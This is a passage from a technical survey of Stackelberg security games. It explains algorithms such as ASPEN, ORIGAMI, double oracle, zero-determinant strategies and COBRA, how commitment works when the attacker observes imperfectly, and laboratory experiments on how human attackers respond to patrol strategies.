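ASPEN would have to do this for each target the attacker might choose, but it can skip most of them. A version of ORIGAMI with relaxed scheduling limits quickly gives an upper bound on the defender's payoff if the attacker chooses a given target. ASPEN takes the targets in descending order of this bound and stops when the best payoff it has found is at least as high as the next bound.

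In games with ten marshals, 200 flights and 1,000 tours of five flights each, there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose ten tours. ASPEN needed an average of 941 of these joint schedules to find the optimum. On simple round trips, it was up to six times faster than ERASER-C.

According to *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017), the best exact solver for scheduling air marshals could handle up to 200 flights, far fewer than the approximately 3,500 international flights that left the United States each day. The paper proposes approximate solutions instead, but only for zero-sum games.

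### Why approximation is risky

The exact solution usually makes several targets equally attractive to the attacker, so a small error in coverage can change which one he attacks. In a zero-sum game, this changes the defender's payoff only slightly, because targets that are equally good for him are equally bad for her. In other games, she may lose far more at the target he switches to.

In the game with two targets, the defender guards target 1 two thirds of the time and expects −0.67 from an attack on target 2. If her coverage of target 1 is too high by 0.01, she loses only another 0.01. If it is too low by 0.01, the attacker switches to target 1, which gains him only 0.06 but lowers her payoff to −1.06.

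Greater precision doesn't remove the drop. Of the 0.39 she loses, 0.33 comes from the switch and only 0.06 from the lower coverage. She would still lose 0.34 with an error of 0.001 on the wrong side.

Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, faced this jump when they restricted the leader's probabilities to a grid of allowed values. Suppose the defender of the two targets can only use multiples of one fifth. If she rounds the exact equilibrium to the nearest allowed value, she gets a coverage of 0.6 and a payoff of −1.4. If she instead works out the attacker's response to each allowed value and picks the one that gives her the highest payoff, she chooses 0.8 and gets −0.8. Vorobeychik and Singh take the second approach and prove that a fine enough grid brings the leader's payoff as close to the optimum as she likes.

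Abstraction requires the same care. A solver merges similar targets or actions into a smaller game, solves it, and maps the solution back to the original. The attacker's ties between options may occur at slightly different defender strategies in the smaller game, so the defender should check the attacker's best response in the original game before using the result.

### Road networks and double oracle

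In a city, the attacker also has too many options to list. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* describes a game in which he travels along roads from an entry point to a target, and the attack fails if he meets a guard on the way. Sinha and colleagues mention a road-network problem where he has about 10<sup>18</sup> options.

Solving this game requires knowing which roads are guarded at the same time, as well as how often each one is guarded. Suppose an attacker's route consists of two roads, each guarded half the time. If one guard alternates between them, he always meets her. If two guards cover both roads on half of all days and neither road on the others, he gets through half the time.

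Double oracle methods extend column generation to both players. They start with a few guard placements and a few routes, and solve the small game these form. They then search the full game for the defender's best placement against the attacker's current mix of routes, and for the attacker's best route against the defender's current mix of placements. If either search finds an improvement, they add it to the small game and solve again. When neither does, the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

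This stopping rule finds a Nash equilibrium, which is sufficient on the road network because the game is zero-sum. Double-oracle sampling adapts the approach to general games with several moves. It samples the attacker's possible plans by tree search, and for each promising plan builds a defender strategy to which that plan is a best response. It then keeps the strategy with the highest payoff for the defender. This method uses less time and memory than solving the whole game, but it can miss an important attacker plan.

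### Games played over many rounds

Patrols often continue from day to day, and where a guard is now limits where she can go next. Vorobeychik and Singh illustrate this with one boat that protects five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor. Two targets tie for the highest value, but the boat can't sail directly between them. At each step the attacker sees where the boat is and either waits or attacks. This is a stochastic game, in which the current state and the players' actions determine the probability of each possible next state. Here the state is the boat's position.

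A stationary strategy chooses actions with the same probabilities whenever the game is in the same state, whatever happened before. Such strategies are much easier to compute because the solver needs only one set of probabilities per state, but they are not always good enough for the leader. The 2012 paper included a mistaken proof that they are, and the two researchers later published a corrected version.

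A simple repeated game shows why history can matter. Each night, the defender chooses a light or a heavy patrol and a thief chooses a petty or a serious theft. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Petty theft | Serious theft |
|---|---|---|
| Light patrol | −1, 3 | −6, 5 |
| Heavy patrol | −2, 0 | −4, 1 |

The game has only one state, so a stationary strategy gives the same odds of a light or heavy patrol every night. Whatever those odds are, the thief does better with a serious theft, and the defender's best stationary strategy is to patrol heavily every night, which gives her −4 a night. Suppose she commits instead to light patrols for as long as he sticks to petty theft, and to heavy patrols forever after a single serious one. He can then get 3 every night, or 5 once and 1 every night after that. If he values a payoff tomorrow more than half as much as the same payoff tonight,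 he sticks to petty theft, and she gets −1 a night.

The threat has no effect on a thief who cares only about tonight. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* proves that games with such short-sighted followers, and some other classes of games, have a stationary equilibrium that a fast method finds. The method repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In other games, its result may not be a stationary equilibrium.

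Another line of work lets the leader send signals as well as make threats. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, combines commitment with correlated equilibrium, in which signals coordinate the players' actions. Many algorithms for games with signals need a tree of every possible course of play, which can be enormous even when the rules are simple. If two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of 30, the pile can have only 31 sizes, but there are about 1.3 million ways to empty it. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) avoids the need for this tree in turn-taking games.

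### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids listing strategies by training a policy, a program that chooses actions, through trial and error. *Strategic adversarial analysis of a game theory security model* (Wong, 2025) applies it to a network whose nodes supply the defender with something of value. The defender reinforces some nodes, and the attacker sees which ones before disabling others to cut off the supply. An attacker policy learns to respond to the defences that the current defender policy produces, then the defender policy learns to do well against those responses. These two steps repeat until neither side's choice changes.

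On a random network of 30 nodes, the defender policy learned to protect three nodes whose loss would have cut off all supply, but the attacker policy still disabled a large part of the network. Wong reports that the method doesn't yet reach an equilibrium reliably, and that success depends on the initial training settings and on how equilibrium is defined. The defender policy also learns from an attacker policy that only approximates a best response, so a defence may look better than it is if the attacker policy has had little training against it.

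*Solving Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a platform for developing and comparing learning algorithms in city policing games with more than two players.

### Zero-determinant strategies

In moving target defence, the defender of a computer network keeps shifting protection from one system to another. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) model this in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* as a repeated game with $K$ targets. Each round, the defender protects one target and the attacker attacks one. Each player's probability of choosing a given target may depend on what both did in the previous round. Finding the strong Stackelberg equilibrium of this game is hard, so the paper proposes a substitute that takes less computation.

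A zero-determinant strategy, an idea from research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, lets one player force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs:

$$\alpha\,\bar u_d+\beta\,\bar u_a+\gamma=0.$$

The relation holds whatever the attacker does. To see how this can work, give each target $k$ a score $\phi_k$. The defender chooses her probabilities of protecting each target so that the expected change in the protected target's score from one round to the next equals $\alpha u_d+\beta u_a+\gamma$ for the round just played. Because the score is bounded, its long-run average change is zero, and so is the long-run average of $\alpha u_d+\beta u_a+\gamma$.

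She can do this only if the required changes are possible. Write $L^c(k)$ and $L^u(k)$ for the value of $\alpha u_d+\beta u_a+\gamma$ after an attack on target $k$ when it is covered and uncovered. Cheng and colleagues prove that the strategy exists exactly when there are scores, with the lowest set to zero, such that for every target

$$-\phi_k\le L^c(k)\le\phi^{\max}-\phi_k,\qquad -\min_{j\ne k}\phi_j\le L^u(k)\le\phi^{\max}-\max_{j\ne k}\phi_j.$$

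The left-hand condition applies when the defender was protecting $k$, in which case her score can fall by at most $\phi_k$ and rise by at most $\phi^{\max}-\phi_k$. The right-hand condition applies when she was protecting another target, and the change must be possible from every such target.

This requirement is almost never met when there are five or more targets with unrelated payoffs. If $k$ has neither the highest nor the lowest score, the defender might have been protecting the highest-scoring target, from which her score can't rise, or the lowest-scoring one, from which it can't fall, so $L^u(k)$ must be zero. If we plot each target's uncovered payoffs as a point, with the defender's on one axis and the attacker's on the other, all but two of the points must therefore lie on a single straight line.

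A zero-determinant strategy can at best match the equilibrium against an attacker who best responds, since the equilibrium is the defender's best choice among all strategies. Cheng and colleagues give linear conditions under which it does match. In their simulated network of connected devices, the zero-determinant strategy gave the defender slightly less than the equilibrium in most settings and the same in some. They also simulated a client checking the work of an online worker who switches between honest and malicious behaviour every 10, 20 or 50 rounds. When the worker started as malicious, the zero-determinant strategy earned the client more on average than the equilibrium strategy.

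Zero-determinant strategies are attractive mainly because they take less time to compute than the equilibrium. With $K$ targets, the program used to find the equilibrium has $K^3$ yes-or-no variables (3,375 for 15 targets), so its worst-case running time grows like $2^{K^3}$, while the time to compute a zero-determinant strategy grows like $K^3$. In random games with up to 15 targets, the equilibrium took much longer to compute on average, and the gap widened as the number of targets grew.

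That comparison is with the equilibrium of the repeated game, where strategies can depend on the previous round. A defender who doesn't need to react to the previous round could solve a single round with ORIGAMI and use the resulting odds every time. The payoffs in the device network meet ORIGAMI's conditions, and the algorithm can handle far more than 15 targets. She might lose some benefit by not reacting to the attacker's past choices, but Cheng and colleagues don't test how much, or whether a zero-determinant strategy would do better than these fixed odds.

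## Whether the attacker sees the defender's commitment

Watching an airport for months takes time and money, and the police may notice the watcher. If the officers wear plain clothes, he may see little. Korzhyk and colleagues accept that some attackers will therefore strike without studying the patrols. Such an attacker has to guess how likely the defender is to guard each target, as he would if both sides moved at once, so the defender may lose the advantage of committing first.

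Committing can even leave the leader worse off. In the small game with rows a and b, her best commitment gets the follower to play column d only if he sees it. If he can't, he expects row a and plays column c, so she averages 5/3 instead of the 2 she would get by always playing a.

There is some evidence that terrorists gather information before they attack. Korzhyk and colleagues cite studies of how terrorists choose targets, and an al-Qaeda training manual which shows that planners get much of their information from public sources. But an attacker is unlikely to learn from public sources whether dogs visit a terminal on 45 or 59 percent of days. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) warn in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* that noisy observation can erase the difference between leading and moving simultaneously, though they solve a model in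 which the attacker sees the defender's odds.

### A small chance of misreading the leader

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through the example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
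|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

In simultaneous play, the leader chooses C because it gives her 1 more than S in either column. The follower's best response is also C, so she gets 4. If she commits to S and he sees the commitment, he plays S too and she gets 5.

Now suppose he reads her move correctly 99 percent of the time. If he is certain that she plays S, he treats any sign of C as a misreading and plays S anyway. She can then switch to C without changing his behaviour, and get 6, so she does not play S for certain in any equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one from simultaneous play, in which he ignores what he sees. This holds however small the chance of error is.

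The argument depends on leaving out mixed strategies, as van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out. If the chance of error is $\varepsilon$, there is another equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The follower always plays S when he sees S. When he sees C, he plays S with probability

$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

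With an error rate of 1 percent, a sign of C is as likely to be a misreading as a real C, so he is willing to play either column. He then plays S just under half the time, which is enough to stop her from switching to C more often. She gets about 4.99, almost the full value of commitment. Turocy finds this kind of equilibrium as long as the follower reads with at least 75 percent accuracy.

There is also a third equilibrium, in which she rarely plays S, so predicting which one players will reach requires a selection rule. Van Damme and Hurkens propose one that picks the equilibrium close to full commitment. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) prove in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that unless the payoffs are exceptional, small noise leaves at least one outcome of the noiseless game almost unchanged.

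In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the two predictions on students playing for money. The leader's move was in a sealed envelope, and the follower read a label that was wrong either 1 or 10 percent of the time. With 10 percent errors, only 7 of 20 leaders chose S in the first round, compared with 15 of 20 when followers saw the actual move. But followers mostly trusted the label, and leaders learned this. In a longer session with the same error rate, 9 of 11 leaders chose S in each of the last three rounds. Followers in Bagwell's pure equilibrium play C whatever they see, but those in the experiment played C in only 16 of the 212 cases where the label read S.

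Commitment can also lose its value when observing the leader's move reduces the follower's payoff, even slightly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the follower couldn't observe the move. A follower who is already sure of the leader's move won't accept a lower payoff to see it, and if he isn't looking, she has no reason to stick to it. Commitment regains its value under quantal response, a model in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one.

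In all these games the follower tries to see a single move, whereas an attacker watching an airport sees a new placement each day and tries to infer the probabilities used to choose them. The defender can also avoid the problem if the same coverage is best for her whether the attacker has been watching or has seen nothing.

### When the Stackelberg coverage is also the Nash coverage

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in a large class of security games, every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. In these games, the attacker hits one target, and a guard who can cover a schedule, meaning a set of targets that one guard can cover together, can also cover any part of it and skip the rest. The airport meets the condition on guards because each dog team covers a single terminal.

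The proof, like ORIGAMI, uses the minimax strategy, which is the coverage that minimises the attacker's best payoff. This differs from the maximin strategy, which depends only on the defender's own payoffs.

The first step is to show that the Nash coverages are exactly the minimax coverages. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the attacker hits target $t$, and let $\Delta_d(t)$ be the amount that a guard there improves the defender's payoff from an attack. Extra coverage at $t$ is then worth $a_t\Delta_d(t)$ to her per unit. Now imagine a zero-sum version of the game, in which she only wants to hurt the attacker. If a guard at $t$ costs him $\Delta_a(t)$, and he hits targets with probabilities $\bar a_t$, extra coverage is worth $\bar a_t\Delta_a(t)$ to her. Choose these probabilities as

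$$\bar a_t=\lambda\,a_t\,\frac{\Delta_d(t)}{\Delta_a(t)},$$

where $\lambda$ makes them add up to 1. The value of extra coverage in one game is then a fixed multiple of its value in the other, so she ranks all coverages the same way in both. The attacker's payoffs haven't changed, and he uses the same targets. Every equilibrium of the original game therefore has a counterpart in the zero-sum game with the same coverage, and in a zero-sum game the equilibrium coverages are the minimax ones.

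The second step is to show that a strong Stackelberg coverage must be minimax. If it weren't, the attacker would get more from his tied targets than the minimax coverage allows him anywhere. The defender could then start from the minimax coverage and reduce it at those targets until they were tied again, each slightly better for him than any target outside the group. Each would still have more coverage than in the supposed equilibrium, so she would be better off whichever he attacked, and the supposed equilibrium was not her best commitment. This step needs the condition on schedules because she has to be able to reduce the coverage of some targets without changing that of others.

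Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that the Nash equilibria are interchangeable. Any equilibrium coverage is a best response to any equilibrium mix of attacks, so the defender can't pick the wrong one. If identical guards can each cover any single target, she has only one equilibrium coverage, except when the payoffs coincide in a particular way.

In the game with two targets, the coverage of 2/3 already makes both targets equally good for the attacker. For a Nash equilibrium, the defender must also have no reason to move her guard. A guard improves her payoff by 6 if the attack comes at target 1 and by 1 if it comes at target 2, so the attacker has to hit target 1 with probability 1/7. Her expected payoff is then

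$$\tfrac17\times(-1)+\tfrac67\times\left(-\tfrac23\right)=-\tfrac57,$$

or about −0.71, instead of −2/3. Her coverage is the same, but she no longer benefits from a tie-break in her favour.

This makes a much bigger difference in the game of pirates and treasure. There the attacker goes to door 3 in 40 percent of cases, because a guard at that door helps the defender least, and to door 7 in only 10 percent. The defender's expected payoff is −0.70, compared with the predicted 0.38.

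An attacker who expects the equilibrium coverage gains nothing from surveillance, since all the tied targets are equally good for him. But he also has no reason to attack them with the exact probabilities that the Nash equilibrium requires, and he can't work those out without knowing the defender's payoffs. In the game with two targets, she gets −1 if he always attacks target 1. She could instead raise that target's coverage from 2/3 to 5/7, the maximin strategy, which guarantees her −5/7 whatever he sees or does. This equals her Nash payoff and is less than 0.05 below what the equilibrium coverage would give her against an attacker who sees it and breaks ties in her favour.

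### Tours and multiple attacks

The result can fail when guards have to cover whole schedules. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard, who covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Target 2 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| Target 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
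| Target 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker never wants target 3 or 4, and the defender wants him to hit target 1. If she guards targets 1 and 2 more than half the time, he prefers target 2. Her best commitment is therefore to guard targets 1 and 2 on half the days and targets 3 and 4 on the rest. This gives her a payoff of 9.5. If he can't see her odds, guarding targets 3 and 4 achieves nothing. In the Nash equilibrium she always guards targets 1 and 2, he hits target 2, and her payoff is −2.

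Even where the theorem applies, the defender's payoff can depend heavily on whether the attacker sees her coverage probabilities. If the guard could cover target 2 alone, the condition on schedules would hold, and the defender would cover target 2 every day and target 1 on two thirds of days. This is both a strong Stackelberg coverage and a Nash coverage, but her predicted Stackelberg value would be about 9.67, while her Nash payoff would still be −2. If an attacker who can't see the probabilities ever chose target 1, she would want to guard it every day, so in equilibrium he always chooses target 2.

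Air marshals don't meet the condition because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but the marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

The result can also fail when the attacker hits several targets at once. In another example, one guard protects three targets against two simultaneous attacks. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded. At each of the other two targets, she loses 3 if it is attacked while unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker can see how likely she is to guard each target, she guards target 1 two thirds of the time to keep him away from it, and her expected payoff is −5. If he can't, guarding target 1 doesn't deter him and reduces her loss by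 only 1, so she uses the guard on the other two targets instead. He always attacks target 1 and splits his second attack evenly between the others, and her expected payoff is −12.5.

Korzhyk and colleagues used random games to test how often the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies differ. They generated 1,000 games with ten targets for each combination of settings, computed a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of each game with DOBSS, and checked whether any mix of attacks would make the defender's strategy part of a Nash equilibrium. When there was a single attack and guards had to cover targets in groups of two or three, the strategies differed in fewer than 6 percent of games. This share fell to zero as the number of available schedules grew, which is encouraging for the air marshals, who mostly fly pairs of flights and have many pairs to choose from. With two or three simultaneous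 attacks, the strategies differed in many games across a wide range of settings. The experiment doesn't measure how much the defender loses in those games.

### Attackers who see part of the pattern

A defender rarely knows whether anyone is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore propose a model in which the attacker has some chance of seeing the defender's coverage probabilities and otherwise sees nothing. They prove that if a strong Stackelberg coverage is also a Nash coverage, it remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that chance is. In that case, the airport police, for example, would not need to estimate the chance that an attacker is watching.

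In other games, the leader may need to randomize secretly between commitments. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives an example in which the leader chooses between two rows and the follower sees her probabilities 99 percent of the time. Her best commitments are to play the first row either eight ninths or one ninth of the time. If she always chose the same commitment, a follower who couldn't see it would expect it, and the leader could gain by switching to the other. In equilibrium, she secretly picks one of the two with equal probability, then lets the follower observe the probabilities she picked. To solve such games, the paper's algorithm builds a list of possible commitments, alternating between a Nash solver and a Stackelberg solver until no new commitment would help.

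Many attackers will have seen some patrols, but too few to know how often each target is guarded. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, models an attacker who watches a fixed number of patrols, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule and attacks the target that then looks best. In the game with two targets, if he starts by treating every coverage probability for target 1 as equally likely and sees the guard there on $k$ of $n$ days, he estimates that target's coverage as $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

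Suppose the attacker watches for three days while the defender uses the equilibrium coverage of 2/3 at target 1. He attacks target 2 only if his estimate of that coverage is above 2/3, which requires him to see the guard at target 1 on all three days. The chance of this is 8/27, or about 30 percent. Otherwise he attacks target 1. The defender's expected payoff is therefore −0.90 instead of the predicted −0.67.

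If the defender knows that the attacker will watch for exactly three days, she can do better by guarding target 1 on 84 percent of days. He then chooses target 2 more often, and when he goes to target 1 he usually meets the guard. Her expected payoff rises to −0.48, which is better than she could get from any commitment that he fully observes. But if he knows the odds, the same strategy gives her −0.84.

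Longer surveillance doesn't raise the defender's payoff to the predicted value, because at a coverage of 2/3 the attacker finds the two targets equally attractive. However long he watches, his estimate falls below 2/3 about half the time, so her payoff approaches −0.83. She can break the tie by guarding target 1 slightly more often, but he has to notice the difference. At a coverage of 0.70, he would need to watch about 750 patrols to have a 98 percent chance of estimating it above 2/3.

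More surveillance by the attacker can sometimes help the defender. An and colleagues describe a zero-sum game in which one guard protects two targets, worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. The defender's best expected payoff is −0.497 if the attacker watches one patrol and about −0.47 if he watches two. When he sees the guard once at each target, he assumes that both are covered equally and attacks the more valuable one, so she can gain by guarding that one 61 percent of the time. An and colleagues caution that such a finely tuned strategy could backfire if she is slightly wrong about how long he has watched. Against an attacker who has watched only one patrol, this coverage gives her −0.52. Their experiments nevertheless show that the defender can do significantly better by allowing for limited surveillance, even when she is unsure how many patrols he has seen.

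The attacker may also misread the patrols he sees, and guards may not follow the planned probabilities exactly. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* shows that earlier strategies perform poorly under these conditions. People may not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Pita and colleagues (2010) tested human players under four levels of observation.

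### Computing Nash equilibria for several types

Where Stackelberg and Nash strategies differ, a defender who doubts that the attacker can see her commitment may want to compute a Nash equilibrium instead. Finding a given player's best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in general two-player games. For ordinary security games, however, *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) proves that the defender can find her best and worst Nash equilibria in polynomial time exactly when she can find her best response to a given mix of attacks in polynomial time.

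No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time method can find a Bayes-Nash equilibrium when the defender faces several types of attacker, even if her guards can stand at any target. In this equilibrium, each type's attack is a best response to the odds that the defender guards each target, and those odds are a best response to the attacks she expects across all types. *Open problem*, which Vincent Conitzer first prepared for a research programme in 2015, poses this question.

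Conitzer notes that the best commitment is usually easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, but that the reverse seems true in these security games. He and his collaborators have shown that finding the best commitment is NP-hard. Their algorithm for Bayes-Nash equilibria seems fast, although they can't prove that it always runs in polynomial time. A similar algorithm does always run in polynomial time when there is a single type of attacker who can hit several targets, a case where the Stackelberg and Nash strategies often differ. They can also show that the Bayes-Nash equilibria are interchangeable, so the defender doesn't have to guess which one the attackers have in mind.

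## How human attackers respond to the equilibrium strategy

An attacker who knows the coverage of every target still has to work out which target is best for him. In the game of pirates and treasure, he has to weigh eight pairs of payoffs by eight probabilities to gain less than half a point against the equilibrium strategy. Two laboratory studies, from 2010 and 2013, provided the founding evidence on how much the defender loses when people don't choose as the equilibrium assumes.

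### The pirate experiment

Pita and colleagues built the pirate game for the first of these studies. In the main part of the study, 178 engineering students played the thief, and a computer placed the three pirates according to one of six strategies: the equilibrium strategy from DOBSS, maximin, equal coverage, and three versions of COBRA, a new method that allows for human error. Each student started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point, and took home $13.09 on average. Forty students played each combination of strategy, payoffs and information.

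The students always knew their own and the pirates' payoffs for each door. In some games they had no information about how the pirates guarded the doors, in others they first watched the pirates take up positions 5 or 20 times, and in the rest they saw the exact coverage of every door.

The experiment used four sets of payoffs. Set one is the table of eight doors that introduced the pirate game. The researchers chose the first three sets so that small departures from the predicted choice could hurt the defender badly. Under the equilibrium strategy, the defender gets −4.56 in set one, −4.21 in set two and −3.16 in set three if the attacker picks the tied door that is worst for her. Set four is zero-sum.

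### How COBRA hedges

COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption) relaxes two assumptions in DOBSS. The first is that the attacker always finds his best response. COBRA allows him to choose any door whose payoff is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of his best, and it maximises the defender's payoff at whichever of these doors is worst for her. The experiment set the margin at 2.5 points, which included roughly half of the doors.

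The second is that he believes the true odds. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and are slow to give up this starting point as they learn more. COBRA builds in this anchoring bias by assuming that the attacker believes a blend of equal odds and the true ones. Three guards spread evenly over eight doors give a coverage of 3/8, so he perceives a door with true coverage $c_t$ as having coverage

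$$c'_t=\alpha\cdot\tfrac38+(1-\alpha)\,c_t.$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the attacker ignores what he has seen, and when $\alpha$ is 0, he perceives the coverage correctly. If $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0, COBRA gives the equilibrium strategy. If $\varepsilon$ is so large that every door falls within it, COBRA gives maximin.

Doors 1 and 6 in set one show how the two parts interact. With $\alpha$ at 0, COBRA assigns about 0.07 of a guard to each, just enough to push the attacker's payoff there more than 2.5 points below his best. With $\alpha$ at 0.37, COBRA models him as perceiving a coverage of 0.14 at these doors even with no guards there. This is enough to deter him in the model, so COBRA leaves both doors unguarded and uses the guards elsewhere. The resulting strategy differs from the equilibrium strategy as follows.

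| Door | Equilibrium coverage | Defender's payoff | COBRA coverage (α = 0.37) | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5.00 | 0 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −0.96 | 0.64 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 0.51 | −1.37 | 0.63 | −0.29 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.52 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.55 | −0.29 |
| 8 | 0.27 | −4.56 | 0.40 | −3.32 |

The equilibrium strategy makes six doors equally good for the attacker and has a predicted value of 0.38 for the defender. COBRA's predicted value is lower, at −0.29, but the defender gets it whichever of five doors the attacker chooses.

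### What the students did

When students could see the exact coverage in set one, the equilibrium strategy earned the defender −2.19 on average, compared with −0.33 for the COBRA strategy in the table. Only 5 of the 40 students who faced the equilibrium strategy chose door 7, the choice the calculation assumes. Against COBRA, 38 of 40 students chose one of the five equalised doors. Maximin also did better than the equilibrium strategy here, since it never gives the defender less than −1.62.

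Pita and colleagues combined the data from sets one and two for the games in which students had some information about the guards. The version of COBRA that kept the same $\alpha$ at every level of information did significantly better than every other strategy (p ≤ 0.033 in each comparison). The payoffs varied so widely that the statistical test left out the highest and lowest fifth of the results, so it compared typical outcomes and gave little weight to rare large losses.

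More information did not bring the students closer to the prediction. In set one, 20 percent chose door 7 when they knew nothing about the guards, 7.5 percent after 5 observations, 17.5 percent after 20, and 12.5 percent when they saw the exact coverage, which is the rate expected from random choice. Poor surveillance therefore can't be the main reason the equilibrium strategy fell short.

Set three gave the opposite result. When attackers saw the exact coverage, the equilibrium strategy averaged about −1.5 and was significantly better than all the others, including both COBRA versions in the comparison (all p ≤ 0.036). After 5 or 20 observations, it did not differ significantly from COBRA. Apart from the zero-sum set, set three is also where a bad tie-break lowers the defender's payoff least. A cautious strategy gives up some payoff at the doors most likely to be attacked to protect the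 others, and here the protection was worth less than the payoff given up.

The researchers then tested COBRA with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 on 40 new students, and it averaged −1.35. They chose this setting because the first versions had done badly. The gap of 0.15 is small for payoffs that vary this much. The result shows that a different setting might have done as well as the equilibrium strategy, but it doesn't overturn the original finding.

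In the zero-sum set, COBRA without anchoring is also the same as the equilibrium strategy, because the attacker's mistakes can only help the defender there. With full information, no tested version of COBRA improved on this strategy. After 5 observations, COBRA with anchoring did significantly better, because the students had not yet learned which doors the pirates favoured.

Anchoring made the biggest difference when students knew nothing about the guards. In set two, COBRA with $\alpha = 1$ permanently posts one guard at each of doors 1, 4 and 7, which look best to someone who assumes every door is equally likely to be guarded. Of 40 students, 25 chose one of these doors and found a guard there. The defender averaged 0.70, compared with −1.46 for COBRA without anchoring. Anyone who had watched for a few days would have seen the same three doors guarded every time.

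In all three sets that were not zero-sum, an $\alpha$ between the extremes worked better than 0 against students who saw the exact coverage. This doesn't fit the theory behind COBRA, which implies that $\alpha$ should be 0 when players have no need to guess. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to compare doors with similar coverage and choose more predictably when the guards are less evenly spread, but the experiment can't confirm this. In these games, $\alpha$ served as a setting to tune by trial and error, regardless of what the players believed about the odds.

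### Quantal response

COBRA draws a sharp line between doors the attacker might choose and doors he won't. Quantal response replaces the line with a slope. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed it in the 1990s as a model of players who make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In a security game, the probability that the attacker chooses target $t$ is

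$$q_t(\mathbf{c})=\frac{e^{\lambda U_a(t,\mathbf{c})}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_a(k,\mathbf{c})}}.$$

$\lambda$ measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in payoff. If it is 0, he chooses at random. As it grows, he comes closer to always choosing a best response. At $\lambda=1$, he is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a target worth one point more to him than another.

In the earlier game with one guard and two targets, a quantal attacker who faces the equilibrium coverage of 2/3 splits his attacks evenly between the tied targets, so the defender averages −0.83 instead of the predicted −0.67. This holds for any finite $\lambda$, because the model always gives tied targets equal probability. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for any set of tied targets.

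The small adjustment that normally breaks a tie doesn't help much against this attacker. At a coverage of 0.67, target 2 is better for him by 0.02, but he still attacks target 1 almost half the time. The defender has to make the difference large enough for him to notice. For an attacker with $\lambda=1$, the results are as follows.

| Coverage of target 1 | Share of attacks on target 1 | Defender's payoff, quantal attacker | Defender's payoff, perfect attacker |
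|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 50% | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| 0.75 | 38% | −0.66 | −0.75 |
| 0.83 | 27% | −0.61 | −0.83 |
| 0.90 | 20% | −0.64 | −0.90 |

The defender's best choice is to cover target 1 with a probability of about 0.83, which earns her −0.61. The extra guarding makes target 1 clearly worse for the attacker, so he attacks it less often, and when he does, he usually meets the guard. Guarding target 1 any more would leave target 2 too exposed. But if the attacker turns out to choose perfectly, he always attacks target 2, and she gets −0.83 instead of −0.67.

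BRQR, short for Best Response to Quantal Response, applies the same idea to any number of targets. It looks for the coverage that maximises

$$\sum_t q_t(\mathbf{c})\,U_d(t,\mathbf{c}).$$

Changing the coverage alters both the attack probabilities and the payoffs, so the defender's expected payoff can have several peaks. BRQR climbs to the nearest peak from each of 300 random coverages and keeps the highest, but it may still miss the best one. *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games* (Yang, Ordonez and Tambe, 2012) removes this weakness for guards who can stand anywhere. Its method starts with a trial payoff, tests whether any coverage reaches it, and raises or lowers it accordingly. A change of variables makes each test a convex problem, which has no false peaks, so the method can get as close to the optimum as the user wants.

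### The online experiment

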